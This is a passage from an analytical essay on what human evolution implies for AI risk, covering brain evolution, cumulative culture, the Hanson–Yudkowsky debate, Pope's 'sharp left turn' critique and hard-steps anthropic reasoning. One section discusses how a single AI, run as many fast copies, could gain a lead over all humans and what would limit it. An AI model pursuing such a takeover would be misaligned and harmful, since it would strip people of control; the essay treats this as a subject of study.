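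The formulas overstate how strict the limit is because they describe a new mutation that starts from one copy. A population already contains many gene variants that slightly affect the brain, and selection can make many of them more common at once without any reaching fixation. The guppies bred for larger brains gained about 9 per cent in two generations, far too fast for new mutations to have spread. Selection can also act on much smaller advantages than the table suggests when variants are already fairly common. This leaves more room for falling returns than Yudkowsky allows.

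His argument is stronger for complicated machinery. If mutation B helps only animals that already have mutation A, selection barely favours B until A is common. If each step gives a 3 per cent advantage and finishes before the next begins, about 320 steps fit into seven million years. Yudkowsky thinks this is why our brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and many small adjustments but hardly any new parts. If he is right, fairly modest changes to an ape's brain were enough to produce a species that builds cities.

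### When selection misleads us about returns

Yudkowsky gives two ways returns could have fallen without stopping progress. One is that selection on brains became much stronger, since humans compete mostly through their brains, whereas scorpions, for example, compete partly through their armour. He imagines that selection on brains became a thousand times as intense after *Homo erectus* appeared, about 1.8 million years ago. The step from *Homo erectus* to us might then have taken as much selection as all earlier brain evolution since the first animals, and would look quick in the fossil record only because the selection was so intense.

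He accepts that selection on brains almost certainly increased. Progress seems to have sped up, but steady returns under stronger selection would look the same, so he doesn't claim that improvements became easier as brains got better. He adds that anyone who believes in a huge amount of extra selection should also expect humans to be vastly smarter than chimpanzees, since that selection must have achieved something.

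The other exception is sexual selection. If everyone wants the cleverest available mate, being slightly cleverer than your rivals can bring many more offspring, even if it barely helps you solve problems. The reproductive advantage could then stay large while the practical value of each improvement shrank. This effect doesn't apply to a machine predicting how a protein folds, because being slightly better than other machines doesn't bring it a similarly outsized advantage.

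The same is true of any contest in which only rank matters, such as a struggle for status within a group. Nobody knows how much of the selection on our ancestors' brains was of this kind. The fixation formulas put a lower limit on how much each mutation increased the number of offspring. If contests over rank were a large part of human evolution, we can infer little from that limit about how much each mutation improved problem-solving, which is what we want to know.

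### The record of brain size

Yudkowsky's fossil evidence is a graph of brain size published in 2004, which he reads as a straight line or a slight upward curve. Typical figures for fossil skulls fit this reading. *Australopithecus*, an early human relative that walked upright, had a brain of roughly 450 cubic centimetres. *Homo erectus* averaged about 900, though individuals varied widely, and modern humans average about 1,350.

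Yudkowsky puts 3.2 million years between the first two and 1.8 million between the last two. On those dates, brains grew by about 140 cubic centimetres per million years in the earlier period and 250 in the later one. In percentage terms growth was almost constant, at 24 and then 25 per cent per million years, so it didn't slow down on either measure.

Not every branch followed this trend, so larger brains weren't always worth having, even among our close relatives. *Homo floresiensis*, a human species about a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until perhaps 50,000 years ago with a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, and its brain was about 500 cubic centimetres.

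The growth in brain size also stopped. The earliest known members of our species, 300,000 years ago, had brains about as large as ours, though differently shaped. Boats, farms and computers all came later. Brain size is only a rough guide to how well a brain works, as Yudkowsky admits, but a trait that stayed nearly constant can't by itself explain why humans became so much more powerful during that time.

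### Brainpower or culture

Researchers disagree about why human culture is so much more complex than any other animal's. Some think that evolution made individual humans more intelligent and that richer culture followed. Stout and Hecht (2017) call these "individual cognition" accounts. The main rival explanation is that humans surpassed other animals through cumulative culture.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) defend the rival explanation in *The cultural niche*. They grant that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning and reasoning about causes, but they think no individual is nearly smart enough to work out how to live in a harsh environment. They ask the reader to imagine being stranded on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in November.

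You would need warm clothes, which the local Inuit made from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. They sewed their boots with bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread, so the seams kept out water. With no trees for firewood, they burned seal fat in stone lamps with wicks of moss. They hunted the seals by waiting beside breathing holes in the ice with harpoons of antler and bone. You would have to invent all of this before you froze or starved.

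Sir John Franklin's expedition faced much the same problem in 1846, when ice trapped its two ships near the island. The men had a large library and food for three years. They had about two years to learn how to live there, but all of them died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the area for centuries. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and manage sled dogs, and survived with his crew.

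This comparison is less clean than it looks, because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen only a handful. Another of Boyd and colleagues' examples avoids the problem. In the 1820s, an epidemic apparently killed many of the older people among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or fish spears. They remembered that these things existed, and without them they couldn't hunt caribou and caught few fish. But they didn't regain them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make them.

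These cases show that human intelligence can achieve very little without the right knowledge. But acquiring and using that knowledge still takes intelligence. Amundsen learned to live on King William Island in two winters, and no chimpanzee could have done so with the same teachers. It seems that people need some minimum level of individual ability, and above that minimum, what the people around them know can matter more than how clever they are.

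Culture may also improve the way individuals think. *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* includes the claim that chimpanzees raised among people develop a capacity for abstraction that other chimpanzees lack. However, no upbringing has enabled a chimpanzee to do engineering.

### What evolution threw away

In 2008, Yudkowsky observed that a cat's brain learns throughout the cat's life, but what it learned is lost when the cat dies. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, centres a different account of human success on this loss. The "sharp left turn" is a feared event in which an AI's abilities suddenly grow in many domains at once, while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often compare it with the sudden rise of humans.

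Pope argues that our rise was sudden because of a peculiar flaw in evolution. Animals learn a great deal, but only their genes reach the next generation. Once our ancestors could pass on part of what they learned, it began to accumulate. He calculates that if a brain makes two small changes to itself every second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survived in culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

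We shouldn't take that figure literally, since it equates a tiny adjustment in one brain with a round of selection across a whole population. But the explanation doesn't depend on the exact number. On his account, brains improved gradually, and the sudden change came when their learning stopped going to waste.

He thinks AI developers don't have a comparable flaw to fix. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and keeping only a slightly better design for the next learner. He concludes that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, we shouldn't use evolution to predict how fast AI will improve.

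*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* summarises this view as the claim that the gain from preserving what people learned "fully explains" the human jump. Critics dispute this, saying we don't understand what happened with culture well enough to rule out something similar happening with AI.

One of their reasons is that many animals already pass on more than genes. Parents teach their offspring, young animals imitate adults, and beavers inherit dams. Monkeys have neurons that respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it, which might help monkeys imitate. If passing on knowledge brought such enormous benefits and animals already had ways to do it, it is odd that only one lineage took full advantage of them.

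Perhaps some other change made it worthwhile to pass on more knowledge. Culture might have started a second kind of evolution, in which ideas and techniques competed and spread much faster than genes. Critics illustrate the possibility with an imaginary spell that gives an ancestor 50 per cent more offspring if he repeats a short string of information exactly. Our ancestors could have had plenty of capacity to learn the spell for ages, but nothing would happen until somebody stumbled on it. If human culture began like that, an unexpected discovery in AI could also cause a sudden jump.

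Pope's side can answer that the other channels carry only a limited amount. Each young animal may start with a fixed advantage from its parents, but no stock of knowledge grows from one generation to the next. Boyd and Richerson's account of why culture rarely gets started also explains how such a large benefit could go unused. Neither point shows what started the growth among our ancestors. Modern human minds aren't decisive evidence either, because thousands of generations of culture have changed them since.

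Critics also argue that AI training involves similar waste. Developers can save useful conversations and train later models on them, but when Pope wrote, the language model GPT-4 did not retain what a user taught it in one conversation when the user started another.

Pope thinks very rapid progress could still happen if AI systems took over more and more of AI research, or if they went looking for the data they needed to learn new skills. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and easier to study in advance. His argument removes one reason for expecting a sudden jump, but there may be others.

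### What evolution was selecting for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, gives another reason for caution about the gap between humans and chimpanzees. He argues that chimpanzees don't get ahead by doing science, designing technology or building up culture, so evolution wasn't mainly selecting them for the abilities that later made humans powerful. We shouldn't be surprised, then, if a few simple changes would make a chimpanzee much better at those things.

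Human technology may have advanced so quickly because selection had only just begun to favour the abilities behind it. Cats offer a comparison. They are poor at guarding sheep, but nobody has bred them for it, so this doesn't show that the task is hard. A serious attempt to breed them for it might make rapid progress at first.

*Changing selection pressures argument*, a wiki entry, dates this point to 2018 and applies it to AI. Developers want useful systems from the beginning, so they will select for something like scientific ability all along. If so, AI progress should be more continuous than the jump from apes to humans.

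The argument weakens Yudkowsky's inference from the size of that jump, because humans and chimpanzees may differ less in general cognitive ability than in what they can achieve. But it also suggests that small changes to a mind can bring very large gains in power, which counts against the view that intelligence is of little use.

This argument is reassuring about AI only if developers find the simple changes as they go along. A commenter under *Continuing the takeoffs debate* accepts that there probably were simple changes that would have made chimpanzees better at culture, but says the main question is whether human developers would miss such changes too. Unlike evolution, developers are looking for useful abilities, but they may look in the wrong place.

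### Hanson's side

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the 2008 blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about human history. Yudkowsky divided history by what did the designing. Natural selection came first, then human brains with culture, and an AI that could redesign itself might come next. He ranked changes in how a designer works, such as the invention of sex, writing or science, below changes of designer.

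Hanson took this to predict that growth should have sped up most when natural selection and human culture began. He saw little support for that in the fossil record, where the start of human culture is far less noticeable than the first complex cells or the first animals. In more recent history, he counted three great increases in the growth rate, which came with humans, farming and industry. They seemed similar in size, whereas Yudkowsky's theory suggested that the increase that came with humans should have been by far the largest. Hanson also doubted that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

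Yudkowsky replied that population and production are poor measures of how well a process designs things. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10 per cent more energy but hunts 20 per cent better. It will replace the old wolves, but the number of prey is limited, so there may be fewer wolves afterwards. This is a good reason not to judge every improvement by population. But rejecting these measures makes Yudkowsky's theory hard to test, and Hanson asked how Yudkowsky could be so confident in ideas he couldn't connect to the historical record.

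In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary from 2011, Hanson credits culture for the human lead over other species. Language made our culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wide ranges gave us more use for it. He thinks culture brings only small benefits until a species has enough of it, so a small initial difference could grow into a huge gap. On this view, we don't need to suppose that human brains had a powerful new design. Chimpanzees may be clever enough for some simple jobs in human society, but like most animals they won't take our orders.

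He also explains that this lead was so one-sided because chimpanzees couldn't copy humans well enough to benefit when humans developed culture first. When some people invented farming or industry, by contrast, others could copy them, trade with them and share in the gains. The size of a leader's advantage therefore depends partly on how much others can learn from the leader.

Hanson's account explains the single leader at least as well as Yudkowsky's does, and it makes no claim about the returns from improving brains. It doesn't explain why humans alone could use culture so well, and the reason presumably lies partly in our brains. But a small difference in brains could be enough if culture accounted for the rest of our lead.

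### How dominant humans are

Humans make up about 36 per cent of the weight of all living mammals, livestock another 60 per cent, and wild mammals, from mice to whales, the remaining 4 per cent. The total weight of wild land mammals is about a seventh of what it was in prehistoric times. Farming occupies nearly half of the world's habitable land. There are more than eight billion people and at most about 300,000 chimpanzees.

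A species' total weight is a poor measure of its power. Humans account for only about 0.01 per cent of the living matter on Earth, most of which is in plants. Livestock outweigh us by about two thirds, but we decide how many of them there are and where they live, which is the kind of control the risk arguments are about.

These facts make it hard to maintain that general intelligence is useless to those who also have a large stock of knowledge. The usefulness reading is then limited to the claim that a little more intelligence wouldn't have helped most animals. Human dominance doesn't refute this claim, because an ape slightly cleverer than its neighbours two million years ago got no farms or cities from its extra intelligence. Those benefits came long after natural selection had largely shaped the human brain.

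Our large numbers and our control of the planet also came late in the history of our own species. About 12,000 years ago, just before farming began, there were probably between one and ten million people. *Homo sapiens* was a fairly uncommon animal for roughly 96 per cent of its existence so far. Hunter-gatherers were already unusually capable, since they had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. They may have helped to wipe out many large mammals on the way, though researchers dispute how much of that was due to changes in climate. But they couldn't control the planet as we do now.

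### From a species to a single machine

The history of our species is weak evidence that one machine could overpower everyone else, because no individual human ever did anything comparable. Humans gained their lead over other species as a population that kept its discoveries. A modern baby left with a troop of chimpanzees 300,000 years ago would have had no prospect of ruling anything, despite its modern brain. Even a genius would have had no language, no tools except those she could invent, and nobody to carry on her work.

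A machine would start from a very different position, since it could learn from what people have already written and its owners could run many copies. The copies could share what they learned much more easily than people do. We may call a million closely cooperating copies a single machine, but for this purpose they are more like a population.

Speed could shorten the process too. The transcript of the 2011 debate includes an argument about a machine that works like a brain but a million times as fast, so that it does a year of thinking in 31 seconds. At that rate, 300,000 years of thinking would take less than four months. But our ancestors spent much of that time trying things out, and thinking faster doesn't speed up physical processes such as the growth of seeds.

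Yudkowsky also thinks matching human civilisation is easier than it sounds. The seven billion human brains that existed when he was writing performed about 10<sup>26</sup> basic operations per second in total, but most people aren't scientists, and scientists spend much of their time on other things. They also need years of schooling, share ideas slowly through speech and writing, and often duplicate one another's work. He suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity effectively applies to an important scientific problem.

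He offers this as a suspicion, and it leaves out part of what a civilisation does. Scientists depend on other people to mine metals, repair power lines and notice when a new tool breaks. A machine that had copied every book would still lack a workforce and mines, so it would have to rely on human society for this work or replace the people who do it.

A machine would also face different opposition. Chimpanzees couldn't study human culture and adopt the useful parts, but people can study a machine, copy its methods and build rivals to it. Farming and industry, for example, spread to people who hadn't invented them. To gain a large lead over everyone else, the machine would have to improve faster than its advances leaked out, or do things that others couldn't copy even after seeing them done.

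## What observers can infer from their own evolution

The rise of humans is evidence that general intelligence can be very useful. It is much weaker evidence about how hard general intelligence is to produce, because we would not be here to consider the question if evolution had not produced it.

Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec both argue that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably do the same before long. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) object that we would see that evolution had succeeded however unlikely that was. Suppose that only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life ever produces intelligence. Anyone who considers the question would still live on a planet where intelligence evolved, since the other planets have no observers. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because all our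 evidence comes from a place that produced observers.

Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. We could have evolved on a planet without sonar, so finding it here suggests that it evolves fairly easily. If we began undecided between a theory on which 1 per cent of planets with intelligent life have sonar and one on which they all do, finding it would make the second theory a hundred times as likely as the first. We can't reason about intelligence this way, because we were certain to find it on our own planet.

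The effect also affects what we can infer from Mayr's count of one civilisation among 50 billion species. It guarantees that we find at least one intelligent species, but not that we find only one. Our uniqueness could therefore still be evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve, unless the first intelligent species tends to prevent others from evolving.

### Why the date matters

We were bound to find that intelligence had evolved on Earth, but not that it had evolved so late in the planet's habitable period. The physicist Brandon Carter based an argument on this late timing in 1983. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable for complex life in another billion years or so. How long evolution usually takes to produce intelligence depends on mutations and ecology, while how long it has depends on the physics of a star. Carter saw no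 reason why the two times should be similar, so he expected one to be far longer than the other.

If evolution usually needs far less time to produce intelligent life than a star allows, we should expect to find ourselves on a young planet. If it usually needs far more, most planets run out of time, and the few that succeed must do so within the habitable period, usually late in it. As *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* explains, our late arrival counts against the first possibility but can't rule out the second. Carter concluded that intelligent life is rare.

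### How hard steps fall in time

Carter supposed that evolution must complete a chain of steps to produce intelligence, and that some of them are hard. A step is hard if its expected waiting time is much longer than the period a planet stays habitable. Candidates include the origin of life and the first complex cells.

Let *T* be the habitable period and β the average wait for a hard step, which is much longer than *T*. In any short interval d*t*, the chance that the step happens is about d*t*/β. This chance is nearly the same throughout the period, because the step has almost certainly not happened yet. So on the rare planets where the step happens in time, it is about equally likely to have happened at any moment in the period.

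Now suppose there are *n* hard steps, each of which can happen only after the one before. The chance that they happen around a particular series of dates is the product of *n* such fractions. The dates don't appear in this product, so every series of dates that fits into *T* in the right order is equally likely. The average waits do appear, but they affect only the chance of overall success:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps within } T) \approx \frac{T^n}{n!\;\beta_1\beta_2\cdots\beta_n}$$

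On planets where all *n* steps succeed, the dates of the steps are therefore like *n* points scattered at random along a line and numbered from left to right. The points create *n* + 1 gaps, including one before the first point and one after the last. If we bend the line into a circle, the place where its ends meet is like one more random point, so all the gaps have the same average length. That length is *T*/(*n* + 1), however hard each step is.

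For example, suppose a planet is habitable for 5 billion years and needs five steps that take 100 billion years each on average. It has about one chance in 384 million of completing them all. If we make one of the steps a thousand times harder, success becomes a thousand times rarer, but the average gap between steps on successful planets is still 833 million years.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a large crowd of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks. Each lock takes longer than five hours on average, so nearly everyone fails. The few who succeed spend about 50 minutes on each lock and have about 50 minutes left at the end. From their records alone, we could hardly tell a lock that takes ten hours on average from one that takes a hundred.

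A simpler case shows why. Lock A takes anywhere from 0 to 200 hours to open, with all times equally likely, and lock B takes anywhere from 0 to 20. Someone opens both in a total of about two hours. A may have taken an hour and a half and B half an hour, or the other way round. A is very unlikely to open so quickly in either case, but each lock is as likely to open after about half an hour as after about an hour and a half, so the two histories are equally probable.

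A successful picker's times can suggest which locks were easy. In an earlier example of Hanson's, which Shulman and Bostrom quote, the picker has one hour to open five locks that take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. One successful picker might take 18 seconds, 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 17 minutes and 19 minutes. We could guess that the first two locks were the easy ones, but the other three times are too close to tell those locks apart.

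A step that took a billion years on Earth might usually take ten billion years or a trillion. We can infer more about the number of hard steps. The time left after the last step should be about as long as the other gaps, so if Earth has 1 billion habitable years left out of 5 billion, we would expect about four hard steps. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in the first four fifths of the period is 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 21 per cent for seven steps and 1 per cent for twenty.

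The estimated number of hard steps depends heavily on how long Earth will stay habitable. Carter first thought it had about 5 billion years left, and proposed one or two hard steps. After other researchers shortened that time, he argued for five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Current estimates of the time left range from about 0.8 to 1.9 billion years. If we count from 4.2 billion years ago, the lower figure suggests about five hard steps and the higher one about two.

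### From ape to human

We can use the same model to ask whether the last step, from ape to human, was a hard one. On the circle, the gap next to a given point is longer than *g* only if all *n* of the other points miss that stretch. So the chance that the gap is no longer than *g* is

$$P(\text{gap} \le g) = 1-\left(1-\frac{g}{T}\right)^n$$

Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees roughly 6 million years ago. With five hard steps and a habitable period of 5 billion years, the probability of a gap of 6 million years or less is about 0.6 per cent. The table shows the chance that a hard step would happen as quickly as ours did if it first became possible at earlier dates.

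| When the last step became possible | Years ago | Chance of its happening by now |
|---|---|---|
| Split from the ancestors of chimpanzees | 6 million | 0.6% |
| Mouse-like ancestors | 50 million | 5% |
| Last common ancestor of birds and mammals | 320 million | 28% |
| First animals | 700 million | 53% |

The figure of 0.6 per cent is the chance of such a short gap if the step was hard, not the chance that the step was hard. To work out the latter, we have to compare the figure with the chance of the same gap if the step was easy. An easy step that takes 6 million years on average has a 63 per cent chance of happening within that time, so the short gap favours "easy" by about a hundred to one. Someone who thought both equally likely should now give "hard" about a 1 per cent chance, and someone who was 90 per cent sure of "hard" should now give it about 8 per cent.

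But the answer depends on when the step first became possible. Suppose that human intelligence needed a very improbable mutation that could have occurred in any fairly clever animal over the last few hundred million years. It would be no great coincidence if that mutation occurred in our lineage 2 million years ago, because any species that becomes intelligent will find the decisive step in its recent past. Two such steps in the last 6 million years would be a great coincidence, because they would have to fall very close together. So Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there has been at most one hard step since the split from chimpanzees, rather than none.

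Yudkowsky goes further and says that the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short for a hard step to be plausible. He thinks a hard step between mouse-like ancestors and humans is improbable, though not quite impossible, and one between spiders and lizards is more plausible. He is right if a hard step in our lineage had to wait for an ape's brain and hands. In that case, the difficulty reading doesn't apply to the part of evolution that most interests its supporters, and whatever was extremely hard came much earlier.

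The model also assumes that a completed step is never lost. Suppose that only a certain kind of ape could become human, and that such apes usually die out within a few million years. The last step would then have to happen soon after these apes appeared or not at all, so we could infer little from a short gap about how hard the step was. Shulman and Bostrom discuss this objection for disasters such as asteroid impacts. They reply that longer periods also give hard steps more chances to happen, which greatly weakens the objection at plausible rates of disaster. Their reply may not cover the ordinary extinction of a small group of apes.

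### Two ways to reason from existing

All this assumes that our existence doesn't itself favour theories on which intelligence is common, and philosophers disagree about that. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this and discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

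Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called your reference class. If that class is everyone God created, all of its members are in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1 per cent are after tails. Being in one of those rooms therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails, or about 99 per cent probable.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you learn your room number, you consider tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails produces a hundred times as many people. Learning the number cancels this preference for tails, so you then consider heads and tails equally likely.

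If we apply SSA to evolved intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved is not, on its own, evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. All such beings come from planets where evolution succeeded, whether those planets are many or few. But we can still learn from when we evolved and from animals outside our own ancestry. The hard-steps argument relies on this kind of reasoning.

SIA, by contrast, strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. If "easy" means that intelligence evolves on most planets with life and "hard" means one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, then "easy" predicts about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many observers like us. No realistic evidence from biology could outweigh that factor. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if the evidence made "hard" a trillion trillion times as probable, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against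 a cent that "hard" is false.

SIA tends to favour the hypothesis that intelligence is moderately hard to evolve, rather than as easy as possible. If intelligence always evolved quickly, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and aliens would probably have reached Earth before we appeared. SIA is also compatible with intelligence being much rarer than one case per solar system, as long as most of the resources that could support observers end up doing so.

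Anyone who uses SIA to dismiss the difficulty reading has to accept some strange conclusions. If you give any chance to an infinite universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain that you live in one. It can also make you nearly certain that you live in a computer simulation, because an advanced civilisation could simulate vast numbers of people with your experiences. SSA has a weakness too, because its answers depend on whom we include in the reference class. In the story of the rooms, heads and tails stay equally likely if you count only people who have learned that they are in the first ten.

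### What octopuses and crows add

On SSA, the selection effect guarantees only that we find the steps that led to us. Octopuses and crows aren't our ancestors, so Shulman can treat their intelligence as evidence that brains like theirs aren't extraordinarily hard to evolve.

He makes an exception for a lucky development that all these animals inherited from a common ancestor, and eyes show how such luck could go unnoticed. Mayr and others cite eyes as a trait that evolved dozens of times, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that all eyes use opsin proteins and some of the same controlling genes, which the animals' common ancestor already had. If opsins were very hard to evolve, eyes would be rare in the universe despite having evolved so often here.

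Animals may also have shared good luck more recently. If large dinosaurs kept both mammals and birds from evolving bigger brains, the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago helped elephants and crows as well as us. Elephants and crows would then be poor evidence of what happens on planets where no asteroid arrives at the right time. This objection applies less to octopuses, because they evolved in the sea.

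We don't know whether a crow's brain could be improved until it matched ours. Shulman and Bostrom compare the crow's brain with a chess program, which can outplay any human but can't easily be turned into a general AI. If crows evolved their abilities in a way that couldn't lead to human intelligence, we can infer little from their evolution about ours. We also can't use any other living animal to judge how easy it is to get from an elephant's intelligence to a human's, so for that step we have to rely on the argument from timing.

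The answer matters for estimating how much computing it would take to build AI by rerunning evolution. If intelligence evolves on only one living planet in a million, a single simulated Earth would almost certainly fail to produce it, and producing it reliably might take about a million simulations.

### The case for rare intelligence

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead chose the steps in advance and used their dates to estimate how hard each one was. Their fullest model has four steps: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence.

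They assumed at first that the average time for each step could be anything from a few minutes to ten billion billion years, with every factor of ten in that range equally likely. Then they updated on the fossil dates, correcting for the fact that we could only have observed the steps succeeding.

Without the dates, the four-step model gave an 18 per cent probability to combinations of waiting times that make intelligent life at least 1 per cent likely during Earth's habitable period. Adding the dates lowered that probability to 0.03 per cent. The updated model gave an 89 per cent probability to combinations that make success less likely than one in 10<sup>24</sup>, which is about one success among all the stars in the observable universe.

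These extreme figures come mostly from the starting assumptions. The fossil dates rule out very short waits, because a step that usually takes a million years would hardly ever take a billion. But they are equally consistent with a wait of a trillion years and one of a billion trillion, because both would leave the same record on a planet where intelligence evolved. So the longer the waits the starting assumptions allow, the rarer intelligence appears to be. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this. In a three-step model, they would have to exclude any average wait above about 40 billion years to leave even a 10 per cent probability that intelligent life had more than a 10 per cent chance of evolving on Earth. They consider that limit unreasonably strict.

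A second, independent case of the same step, such as a form of life on Earth unrelated to all the others, would be stronger evidence against rarity than an earlier date for the step. Even if complex cells had existed 3 billion years ago, an average wait of more than a trillion years would still be possible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that SIA would also overturn the result because it rules out extremely slow steps from the start.

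Their last step is too broad to be useful in the dispute about general intelligence. It runs from sexual reproduction, which they date to 1.2 billion years ago, to the present, so it includes the origin of animals, nervous systems and large brains as well as everything that separates humans from apes. Even if we found that the whole step was hard, we wouldn't know which part made it hard.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a testable prediction about red dwarfs, the most common kind of star. Red dwarfs can last about a trillion years, so hard evolutionary steps would have far more time to happen on planets around them. If those planets were as suitable for life as ours, a typical civilisation would almost certainly live on one of them. We orbit a much shorter-lived star, so they predict that something makes red dwarf planets at least ten thousand times less suitable for life than ours.

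### Waiting for oxygen

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of a reason why intelligence should have been greatly delayed if it usually evolves quickly. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose a reason in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, where they argue that the environment could not have supported humans for most of Earth's history.

Humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, judging from the highest places where people live permanently. The atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of Earth's history. Open fires need about 88 per cent. Complex cells and animals need far less, but they probably could not have appeared until oxygen first built up in the air, between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. On this view, humans appeared late in Earth's history because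 the atmosphere could not support them earlier.

Mills and colleagues also doubt that a step that seems to have happened only once must be improbable, because other cases may have left no trace. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with half a million species of land plant. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned of it.

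In other cases, the first success may have prevented a second. The first organisms to produce oxygen could have outcompeted any latecomers that were still perfecting the chemistry. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have "pulled up the ladder" in the same way, by taking over the niche that Neanderthals or other relatives might have filled.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and the oxygen record alone can't refute it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which two steps became possible only when oxygen was high enough. Fast steps then looked more likely, but the model still gave a probability of more than 60 per cent that intelligence has less than one chance in a trillion of evolving. Delays can therefore explain how intelligence could evolve late without being hard to evolve, but they don't show that it was easy. We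 also don't know that the rise of oxygen was likely. Mills and colleagues think it was only a matter of time once photosynthesis had evolved, but on another planet rocks and volcanic gases might absorb the oxygen for much longer.

Fixed delays would also leave less time for hard steps. Suppose oxygen had to take 2 billion of Earth's 5 billion habitable years to build up. That would leave only 3 billion years for chance events. With 1 billion of those years still remaining, we would expect about two hard steps instead of four.

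Future telescopes could test some of this by analysing the air of planets around other stars. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old Earth-like planets, and Mills and colleagues expect signs of technology to be common too. Finding oxygen would count against early hard steps such as photosynthesis, but it wouldn't show whether the step from ape to human was hard.

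### A threshold for language

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), which concerns the spread of civilisations through space, treats the criticism by Mills and colleagues as a weakness of an earlier model that depends on a particular assumption about how evolution proceeds. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) defends hard steps but reduces them to two, the genetic code and symbolic language. Carter originally suggested a similar pair, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development.

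Their argument depends on a code having to develop together with whatever reads it. Cells use the genetic code to build proteins, but the machinery that reads the code is itself made of proteins that the code describes, so neither is of any use without the other. Language has a similar problem, since a word is of little use if nobody else understands it. Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a threshold. A population that strays slightly from the path gets pushed further away and may settle into a stable state without the code.

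This resembles Boyd and Richerson's valley, in which the ability to copy others has no net benefit until enough animals have it. It would explain why language is rare despite being extremely useful. But Prokopenko and colleagues present it as a conjecture, and even if the path is narrow, a population that gets repeated chances might find it within a few million years.

The timing is a problem for them if language required an ape's brain. They treat everything between the genetic code and language as comparatively easy, but it took about 4 billion years. That leaves little more than a billion years for the two hard steps and the time still to come. The chance that language would then appear within 6 million years of becoming possible is only about 1 per cent. If many animals had been able to acquire it since the common ancestor of birds and mammals, the chance of it appearing within that longer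 period would be about 38 per cent. So to defend language as a hard step, they would do best to show that animals very unlike apes could have acquired it but failed to do so for hundreds of millions of years.

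## Whether what was hard for evolution is hard for engineers

On the difficulty reading of the objection, general intelligence was hard for evolution to produce, so it will be hard for engineers too, and dangerous machines are a long way off. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion follows only if the same things are hard for evolution and for engineers.

Moravec and Chalmers draw the opposite conclusion. Evolution produced intelligence mechanically and without a plan, so they think people can probably produce it too before long. Moravec compared the problem with flight. Birds, bats and insects had proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane.

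Birds were proof that heavier-than-air flight is possible, but people couldn't tell from them how long it would take to build a flying machine. Leonardo da Vinci sketched flying machines in the late fifteenth century, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

Chalmers's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because by "before long" he means within centuries. A critic who expects general AI in 2200 could accept it. In *The Singularity*, his reply to commentators, Chalmers gives the argument from evolution only a secondary role and relies more on brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings on a computer in enough detail to get the same behaviour. He worries that Earth may have been lucky, and that hundreds of millions of years of evolution may involve more complexity than anyone can reproduce. But he doubts that artificial evolution would have to repeat the real history, since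 a quite different route could also lead to an intelligent system.

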